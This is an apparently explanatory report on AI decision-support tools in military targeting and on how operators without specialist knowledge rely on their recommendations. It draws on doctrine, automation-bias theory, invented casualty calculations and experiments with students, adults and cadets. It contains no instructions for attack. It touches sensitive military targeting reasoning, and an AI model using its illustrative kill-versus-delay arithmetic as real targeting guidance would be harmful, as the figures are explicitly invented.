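# Operator Reliance on AI Planning Recommendations and Non-Specialists' Knowledge Gaps

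## What AI planning tools recommend and what the operator has to judge

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. This software is a type of AI decision-support system, which analyses data and suggests options or actions that a person may accept, change or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that when a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Whether harm follows therefore depends heavily on that person and what they know.

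Suppose a military staff wants to stop an enemy army from moving ammunition by rail. A planning tool ranks an electrical substation as the top target because it powers the railway. The tool also gives two strike options, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian casualties, which is close to zero because nobody lives near the site. A loaded train will leave within half an hour, and the officer, a former pilot, has about ten minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. The substation may also power a town's water pumps, which the screen does not show.

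*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar scene in which the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in place, and the system returns a weapon with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer can weigh the extra risk because they can see it. The officer with the substation has a harder problem because the output leaves out the fact that matters.

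It is unclear whether the operator will treat the recommendation as a finding, as one opinion among several, or as something her superiors expect her to approve. It is also unclear whether she can foresee the harm to the town, even if she stops to think about it. She and her commanders may learn something from the long line of research on how people rely on automated aids, but no known experiment has given an AI-made plan to people without the relevant training and measured whether they foresee the harm to civilians. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as medicine, business, simpler military tasks and the records of past attacks.

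### From objective to assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual on choosing and attacking targets, divides the work into six phases, and staffs can run several of them at once. In the first phase, the commander states an objective (here, to halt supply by rail), priorities and limits. AI has a smaller part in this phase than in any other. In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought using AI to set higher aims was still more an aspiration than a practice, though wargames run with AI might shape those aims indirectly.

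In target development, analysts treat the enemy as a set of connected systems and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of an electric power system that runs the railways an army depends on. For each candidate, analysts should work out how much disruption it can withstand and still work, what reserves back it up, and how long repairs would take. For a substation, a power engineer should answer these questions. AI tools now propose and rank candidates. Some use correlations and may flag a person whose daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion.

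Intelligence agencies can then vet a candidate target by reviewing whether the staff has understood its function. Vetting is optional, and the outcome does not bind the commander. The manual reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use (serving civilians as well as the military), because vetting every target would overload the agencies. Somebody on the staff has to suspect dual use before asking for vetting, even in an apparently obvious case such as a substation that feeds both a railway and a town.

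Planners next match weapons to the target and develop options. Software can rank the forces within reach, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. This phase also includes collateral damage estimation, in which military staff, normally trained and certified, predict the civilian harm from a strike before a commander approves it. The commander uses the estimate to apply proportionality, the rule of the law of war that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Some commentators think AI could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure, and the officer with the substation needs such a map.

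The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list of targets. Targets with the most severe expected civilian harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the president. A human still formally approves the targets, but software may already have determined which options the commander sees. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

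After approval, units plan the mission in detail and carry out the strike. When a target is identified too late for the regular cycle, staffs use a shortened process, and the manual allows for the possibility that they know less about the target. AI can help find and track the target and choose a weapon for it.

In the last phase, assessment, AI can help judge the damage from images. Staff measure the strike's effects on the target and the system around it, and they may also assess collateral damage. The manual leaves all other higher-order effects out of this phase. Staff could therefore attack several substations and never find out from their own assessments whether the water supply was affected, which makes it hard to learn from experience.

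### Detecting, ranking and writing

A single interface can combine several kinds of AI tool, which require different things of the operator. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. American forces used it for strikes on 13,000 targets in the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026, or about 340 a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system reduced harm.

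Detection tools look for objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that mark possible targets in satellite or drone images with yellow boxes, which a human analyst should then confirm. In a demonstration reported by DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, created a detection with three mouse clicks, and it then moved into a workflow for action. The operator has to judge whether the box surrounds the right thing, and someone who knows what an electrical transformer looks like from above can often do that from the picture.

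Maven can rank the aircraft and other means available for a strike, and the Pentagon's public demonstrations compare them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Other systems rank the targets themselves. To judge a list of targets, the operator has to know why the first entry matters more than the fifth, which an image seldom shows. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that a target's functions "most often cannot be directly observed", so staff have to infer them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They conclude that the tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and reject the usual view that they are harmless aids.

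Planning tools write courses of action, which are options in a military plan that set out who does what, with which means, where and when. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or potential courses of action. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, want to automate the whole planning phase, from analyzing the mission to developing, wargaming and choosing among options. They also warn that a poor first analysis of the ground and the enemy can lead to a wrong forecast of what the enemy will do, and then to a wrong plan. An operator who sees only the finished plan has little chance of finding an error in that first analysis.

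Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue in Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war* that people who have not worked out a plan themselves are likely to understand the situation less well. They reason from how military planning works and do not measure the effect, but it seems plausible. For example, a staff that spends an afternoon working out how to stop trains will probably ask at some point what else uses the same power supply.

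Operators may also have fewer people to ask. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an American corps using Maven, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Some of the reduction must be in clerical work, because staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. But a cell of 20 is less likely to include someone who knows about power grids.

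### Experts outside their field

An operator is the person who reviews a recommendation and acts on it or passes it on, and can be anyone from an analyst to a commander. A non-specialist is an operator without training in the field needed to judge whether a particular recommendation is sound. This depends on the recommendation rather than on rank or experience, so the same officer can be a specialist for one recommendation and a non-specialist for the next.

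A former pilot may know how to hit a transformer but not how long a replacement takes to arrive. A lawyer can explain proportionality, but applying it requires an estimate of the expected harm, and legal training does not teach how fast disease spreads once a town starts drinking untreated water. An imagery analyst may recognise a school from its roof but not know that displaced families moved in last month. A power engineer could answer the questions about the grid but may not know the limits of the model that produced the recommendations. AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were designed for, and Blanchard and Bruun note that users can find such failures very hard to predict or even notice.

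U.S. Air Force doctrine describes targeting as work for a team of strategists, operators, intelligence staff, lawyers and other specialists. Joint staffs have civil affairs planners who advise on protecting civilians, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect target developers to draw on expertise outside the intelligence agencies. The knowledge the officer lacks therefore often exists somewhere in the organisation, but with ten minutes left she has to realise that she lacks it and know whom to call.

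### Downstream effects and missing context

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define direct effects as the immediate, first-order consequences of a military action, and indirect effects as delayed or displaced consequences that arise through intermediate events. If an attack wrecks a transformer, the damage to the transformer is a direct effect. Downstream effects, which lawyers call reverberating effects, are harm that follows from an attack through a chain of later events. For example, losing the transformer can cut power to water pumps, and the loss of water can lead to disease.

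The military vocabulary does not quite match. The joint manual classifies collateral damage itself as a second-order effect, and its passage on estimating higher-order effects gives diplomatic consequences and the cost of postwar rebuilding as examples. The U.S. Air Force tells planners to consider second- and third-order effects that may help or hinder the campaign. A planner could follow the wording of both passages without ever considering illness in the town.

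Whether she thinks of it depends partly on her contextual knowledge, meaning her knowledge of relevant facts that the system's data omit or misrepresent. The pumps are one example. In other cases the data were once correct but are now out of date. Stewart and Hinds discuss the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. They note that older video of the city would not have reflected how people were behaving during the Taliban takeover and the evacuation. In his remarks on the Iran war, Stanley said the human half of the team would "apply operational art, context, and legal intent", which people can do only if they know the context.

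### Over-reliance, trust and orders

Over-reliance means following a recommendation despite having evidence that called for checking or rejecting it. If a map on the officer's desk shows a pumping station on the same power line and she approves the strike without looking into it, she has over-relied. If she had no map and no other reason for suspicion, the town would suffer just as much, but the cause would be missing knowledge. A warning to be careful with computers would not have told her what to check.

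To stop a flawed recommendation, an operator has to notice that something may be wrong, check it and override the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information, can keep the operator from noticing. It has two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the tool lists the substation as the railway's power supply, and the officer approves the strike even though a new report in her inbox describes diesel engines on that line. In an error of omission, the person misses something the aid did not flag. For example, the list has no warning about water, and the officer does not look for one.

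Writers on military AI do not all define automation bias the same way. Blanchard and Bruun define it as trusting automated outputs more than one's own critical skills. Stewart and Hinds describe it as a failure to challenge the output or search for contrary information. An experimenter can observe a failure to search but usually has to measure trust with a questionnaire, so results under the same label may not be comparable.

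People also err in the other direction, through algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who discards a reliable blast estimate because a computer made it, and guesses instead, may kill people who would have survived if the officer had used it.

Trust is a belief that the tool will do its job, while reliance is something a person does. The officer may distrust the list but approve it because the train is leaving, or trust it but still check it because the procedure requires it. Institutions can also encourage trust. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. Stewart and Hinds cite an investigation that listed training operators to trust the software as one of the major shortfalls.

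An officer may also use a tool because her superiors want it used. By March 2026 every American combatant command had Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had issued a memo giving the system stable funding and pushing for faster adoption. An officer ordered to use Maven is still not obliged to accept any particular recommendation. Classified use of the system rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the Iran war, which Stanley attributed to an "insatiable appetite" among the troops. Those figures measure activity and could be the same whether operators checked every recommendation or none.

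## What theory says about when to accept or override a recommendation

An operator who approves every recommendation may have stopped thinking, or she may have thought about it and concluded that she has no better basis for a decision than the tool. Theories of reliance on automation help to separate these two cases, which a count of approvals cannot do. However, much of the research behind those theories concerns cockpits and control rooms, where operators usually know the job the machine is doing. An officer reviewing a plan to destroy a substation may lack that knowledge.

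### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse means relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it, often because of too many false alarms. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. A headquarters that gives a former pilot ten minutes to judge a strike on a power grid, and nobody to ask, has made this kind of mistake before she decides anything.

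Judging reliance to be excessive requires a standard for the right amount. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, offers a simple one, in which a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and otherwise ignores it.

By this standard, people rely on aids both too much and too little, and it seems to matter whether they see the aid's answer before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of army terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When the students saw an automated aid's answer first, they erred on 27 per cent of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. Some of that difference may arise because the photographs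 the aid got wrong were also harder for people. In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the aid's answer, and at the end they chose whether to stake a small reward on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better, 81 per cent chose their own. The comparison between the two sets of experiments is loose, because one group judged photograph by photograph and the other made a single choice at the end.

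*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how well trust fits a machine's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how closely trust tracks differences in capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability barely changes trust. Specificity is the degree to which people trust particular functions, or trust the machine at particular moments, rather than trusting the whole machine all the time.

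A planning tool may be excellent at finding transformers in satellite images and poor at predicting who will lose their water supply. An officer whose trust lacks specificity carries her confidence in the first function over to the second. Lee and See say that people base trust on a machine's performance, how it works and the purpose it was designed for. The officer will have little record of the tool's performance in predicting effects on civilians, because American assessments of a strike leave out most of its higher-order effects, and she may have only its record of hitting intended targets.

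### Weighing a possible flaw against a delay

The standard of gains and losses can be expressed as a rule with three quantities: p, the operator's probability that a plan contains a serious flaw; H, the harm if the flawed plan goes ahead; and C, the loss from the delay needed to investigate. She should pause when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. Rejecting a plan outright requires a higher probability of a flaw because the staff usually loses more than it would by pausing, since it gives up whatever the strike would have achieved.

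In an invented example, a serious flaw in a plan would kill 40 civilians, and a delay would lead to 2 deaths on average because ammunition would reach the front. The threshold for pausing is therefore a 5 per cent (2/40) probability of a serious flaw. If the officer thinks that 2 per cent of such plans are seriously flawed, the expected harm from accepting one is 0.8 deaths, and she should accept it. If she then sees a pumping station on the same power line and raises her estimate to 30 per cent, the expected harm is 12 deaths, and she should pause.

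The example counts every death equally, which is a moral choice that people can dispute. It also assumes that a pause is certain to prevent the harm. If a check would find only half of the flaws, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets and spare civilians, so the decision cannot rest on this calculation alone.

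Now suppose the officer has no contextual knowledge. She knows that 2 per cent of plans are seriously flawed but cannot tell which ones, so she has to assign each plan a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. If the stakes and time pressure are also the same for every plan, she should treat them all alike, and with a threshold of 5 per cent she should accept them all. Over 1,000 plans, this would lead to 800 deaths, whereas pausing on every plan would lead to 2,000. Her trust could be perfectly calibrated in Lee and See's sense and still have no resolution.

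Deference of this kind can be rational, and armed forces sometimes require it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, they should also monitor the launch closely.

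Rational deference differs from automation bias in how the person treats evidence. An officer who defers for good reason will change her answer when an available report casts doubt on the plan, whereas a biased officer will leave the report unopened or read it and approve the plan anyway. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving operators a relevant clue in some cases and withholding it in others. If operators approve flawed plans equally often with and without the clue, they are either neglecting evidence or failing to understand the clue. Non-specialists could easily misunderstand it, so the experimenter would also have to ask them what they thought it meant.

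The argument for deference has weak points in the military case. The carrier pilots defer to a computer that does a narrow task and fails in obvious ways, while an officer may never learn that a town lost its water. Her figure of 2 per cent would then be a guess, or a number taken from tests of another function. Missing knowledge also distorts her estimate of H. If the screen shows civilian casualties near zero and she knows of nothing else at stake, she will see no reason to pause even if an error is fairly likely.

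The same rule applies to deciding whether to look for evidence. Calling a power engineer takes a minute, so an officer who could call and does not has a poor excuse. If her headquarters employs no engineer, accepting the recommendation may be reasonable given what she knows, but the decision to staff the headquarters without one is unreasonable.

### Following too often and following at the wrong times

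Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers look for why they do worse than the AI, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

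Guo and colleagues start from the cases in which the person and the AI would give different answers. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare four scores:

- B is the score the person actually achieves.
- R₀ is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average.
- R is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the details of each case and both answers, and picks one of them.
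- Rᵐ is the best score such a decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The most that anyone can gain from judging case by case is R − R₀. Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), is the share of that gain a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀), is the share they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

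Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the officer in 30, and that an expert could tell which is which from the details of each case. Then R₀ is 70 and R is 100. The officer follows the tool 80 times and is right in 60 of those cases, and she overrules it 20 times and is right in 10. Her score B is 70, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation. An expert who also had to follow the tool 80 times would score 90. Of the 30 points by which the officer falls short of R, 10 therefore come from following the tool too often and 20 from choosing the wrong cases to overrule.

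An operator with no information about the individual case cannot expect to beat R₀. Telling her to be more sceptical would lower her reliance level, but she would reject sound plans at the same rate as flawed ones.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and co-workers gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Bansal's group had matched the AI's accuracy to that of the participants and suspected that explanations made people over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which is called discrimination loss. The main calculation probably overstates this loss because it treats the details of each question as if they revealed the right answer, which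 makes the ideal score very high. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little from considering her own opinion. In a third experiment, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also predicted yes or no, and no fixed probability threshold linked the two answers. People do not seem to use a stable value of C/H, so the decision rule is a standard for judging operators but a poor description of how they think.

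The method needs a record of what the person would have decided without the AI. An officer who receives a finished plan may never have formed her own view, so researchers applying the method to military planning would have to ask for her view before showing her the plan. They would also need to know which plans were flawed, which is hard when the harm, such as a water shortage, appears weeks later.

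### Notice, check, override

An operator stops a flawed plan only by completing all three steps, and the chance of that is

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(check, given notice) × P(override, given check).

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are seriously flawed. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for military planning.

| Operator | Notice | Check | Override | Flawed plans stopped, out of 20 |
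|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 13 |
| Non-specialist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 3 |
| Non-specialist with perfect checking and overriding | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-specialist who notices half the flaws | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 8 |

The non-specialist in the second row follows up nine out of ten of her suspicions and is usually willing to overrule the machine, but she rarely becomes suspicious. More time and authority would help her stop at most one more flawed plan. If she learned what to look for and noticed half of the flaws, she would stop five more.

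The table probably overstates how well the officer would do, because it assumes she can check a recommendation as skillfully as a specialist. Checking takes knowledge as well as time. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested software that warns of prescribing errors and found that participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and also acted on alerts that were wrong. They conclude that clinicians need to be able to tell when the software is right, and that they can do so only by verifying its advice. A doctor can look a drug up in a reference work, but the officer would need a map of the grid, a list of what it supplies and somebody who can say how long the pumps would run on reserve power.

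An operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has noticed enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

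### Why a more accurate tool can leave harder errors

When flaws are rare, most suspicions are false. Suppose that a specialist suspects 80 per cent of flawed plans and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the tool gets 200 plans in 1,000 wrong, she will suspect 160 flawed plans and 80 sound ones, so two-thirds of her suspicions will be correct. If a better tool gets only 20 wrong, she will suspect 16 flawed plans and 98 sound ones, so only 14 per cent of her suspicions will be correct. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the better tool she will learn from experience that her suspicions are usually wrong.

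People also pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency and automation bias through attention. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A targeting cell with 20 people and a long list would fit this description. However, Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and more complex tasks to increase automation bias in prescribing, but found no effect. Watching a machine while doing something else may differ from deciding whether to take its advice.

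Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison does not quite show this, because the aids differed in steadiness as well as accuracy, and people may stay alert when an aid's performance varies. People who tend to trust machines also do not always monitor them poorly. Lee and See describe an experiment with an aid of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of its failures, compared with 19 per cent for low scorers.

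The errors that remain as a system improves are also likely to be hard to spot, because developers fix the failures that show up in their tests and operators catch the absurd ones. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a usually reliable medical system can give a confident wrong answer on a case unlike its training data, which a busy clinician then has little reason to question. A plan based on last year's map of a city could fail in the same way, and the officer would see the same format and confidence level as usual.

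Even so, a better tool can reduce total harm. Suppose an improvement cuts flawed plans from 200 to 20 per 1,000, while the operator's chance of noticing a flaw falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because she has grown used to good advice. If the other two steps each stay at 0.9, the number of flawed plans that get through falls from about 70 to about 17. But if the staff uses the faster tool to approve five times as many plans, about 84 flawed plans will get through, putting more civilians at risk than before even though the error rate per plan is much lower.

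### Second reviewers, random checks and false alarms

Multiplying the three chances is valid even when the steps affect each other, because each later chance is already conditional on the step before. But raising one chance may change the others. A briefing that makes operators more suspicious may raise the first chance and lower the second, because they don't have time to check so many doubts. A deadline can lower all three.

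Some flaws are also easier to notice than others, which the averages don't show. A non-specialist who notices 20 per cent of flaws may have a one-in-five chance of noticing each one. Or she may notice every flaw that is visible on the screen, such as a school beside the target, and none that depend on knowing how a water system works. The difference matters when a commander adds a second reviewer. If two non-specialists had independent chances of catching each flaw, together they would stop about 6 of the 20 flawed plans, compared with 3 for one reviewer. But if both lack the same knowledge, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed, and adding one engineer would help more than adding several pilots.

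Random checks do not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. Suppose an engineer examines 100 of the 1,000 plans at random and stops nine out of ten flawed plans that he sees, while the non-specialist reviews the rest. Together they would stop about 5 flawed plans. To match the specialist's 13, the engineer would have to examine about two-thirds of all the plans, whereas the specialist needs only about 100 well-chosen checks. Random checks also show how often plans are flawed, which people need to know to judge whether accepting every plan is reasonable.

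Checking a sound plan delays it, and people can die as a result. Using the earlier invented figures of 2 lives lost per delay and 40 per flaw, and assuming false suspicions about 10 per cent of sound plans, the specialist's checks would lose about 205 lives to delay and save about 518. The non-specialist raises as many false alarms but finds few flaws. Her checks would lose about 184 lives and save about 130, so she would do better to ignore her doubts. Wrongly overriding a tool can also kill people directly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

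The result for the non-specialist depends heavily on how much harm a delay does. If a delay led to one death instead of two, her checks would prevent more deaths than they caused. Delay matters more for a loaded train, which may leave within half an hour, than for the substation, which will still be there next week. When a target is fixed and destroying it is not urgent, a false alarm may waste no more than an hour of an engineer's time.

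## Experiments and surveys with the public, cadets and officers on military tasks

Researchers have measured only how people decide about a target when an AI advises them. Nobody has measured how often an operator would stop a flawed military plan. The results seem to conflict. American students and online volunteers deferred to a robot's random advice most of the time, whereas Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore AI labels, and Israeli military personnel trusted a machine's targets less than a human analyst's. These differences are partly due to how the researchers counted, and may also reflect how much the participants could see for themselves.

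### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 undergraduates play the operator of an armed drone. Each student saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, the student answered again, and they then either fired a missile or withdrew.

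Each student did this 12 times. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told the students that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

The robot disagreed with half of the students' answers, whether or not they were right. It had warned the students that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and when it agreed, they kept it 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. After a disagreement, 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification.

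The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced a larger effect. Participants changed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those trials was 41.3 per cent, compared with 65.0 per cent for first answers. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

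A UC Merced press release, *Study* (2024), summarised these results as about two-thirds of people changing their minds and accuracy falling from about 70 to about 50 per cent. But the paper's percentages count decisions, not people, and the fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the trials, people almost always kept their answers, so their accuracy over the whole mission fell by less.

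These people would have scored better if they had ignored the robot, but it is less clear that they had evidence that should have made them reject its advice. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and in the first experiment's practice trial the robot always agreed with them. Students who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task and cannot look at the photograph again has a fairly good reason to defer to it.

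In principle, the number of disagreements could have made students suspect the robot. A student who is right 72 per cent of the time and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will disagree in about a third of trials if their errors are unrelated. This robot disagreed in half. But over 12 trials that is the difference between four disagreements and six, and a student who didn't know her own score could hardly have concluded anything from it.

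The participants showed some judgement. They were more likely to change a first answer that was wrong than one that was right, and less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". But when the robot agreed with them, they became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer could become overconfident in the same way when a planning tool recommends the target she already had in mind.

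A task that uses brief images and gives no feedback can show what people do when their own evidence is weak and they cannot check it. Once the marked photograph had gone, a student in doubt could rely only on her memory or the robot. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets, and they call for studies with soldiers and others with relevant expertise. They also did not compare the robot with a human adviser. People might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger, in which case the result is about advice in general and has little to do with AI.

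Like these students, the officer reviewing the strike on the substation may never learn whether earlier recommendations harmed anyone downstream. Unlike the students, who could take as long as they liked to answer but had nobody to ask, she can phone an engineer.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did include human advisers. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten harder rounds, with 10 or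 7 seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right half the time regardless of how the adviser was described. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

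People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. This rate is much lower than those in the drone experiment partly because it counts every round with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time at random, about half of all recommendations will contradict the first answer. If people almost never switched after the adviser agreed, as in the drone experiment, they must have switched in roughly 45 per cent of disagreements. The gap between the two experiments is therefore smaller than the 23 per cent figure suggests. Participants in the aircraft task could also at least compare the picture with a guide.

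A human analyst described as well tested persuaded people most often. When the adviser was described as still in training, people changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer an algorithm to a person when both are only partly trained.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. They combined quiz answers, use of AI products, programming experience and general familiarity into an index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching answers on AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it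 too much, and those who know a lot judge it better.

The curve is weaker evidence for that than it appears. Half of the advice was right, so a rise in switching from 20 to 25 per cent could mean that people accepted more bad advice, more good advice or both. There were also few participants at the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 got full marks on the two quiz questions. A separate analysis bears more directly on error. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of consequential switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

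Someone who understands machine learning may know nothing about aircraft or water pumps, so practice scores come closer to measuring knowledge of the task. People who got every practice picture wrong changed over 25 per cent of their answers on AI advice, while those who got them all right changed 18 per cent. This makes sense, because people who can do the task need less help. People with high practice scores also distinguished between algorithms, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested one and 16 per cent for one in training, while people with low scores treated the two alike.

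Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to differ from them on such a task, but their next study found a large difference.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The paper gives two sets of rates, which differ because they are based on different trials.

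| Measure, easier rounds only | Trials counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | Rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, modelled | Rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | Rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 per cent is 20 cases out of 516 rounds, but in many of those rounds the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The modelled rates use only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high and are the better guide to what happens when a tool makes a mistake. Their margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, but do not overlap.

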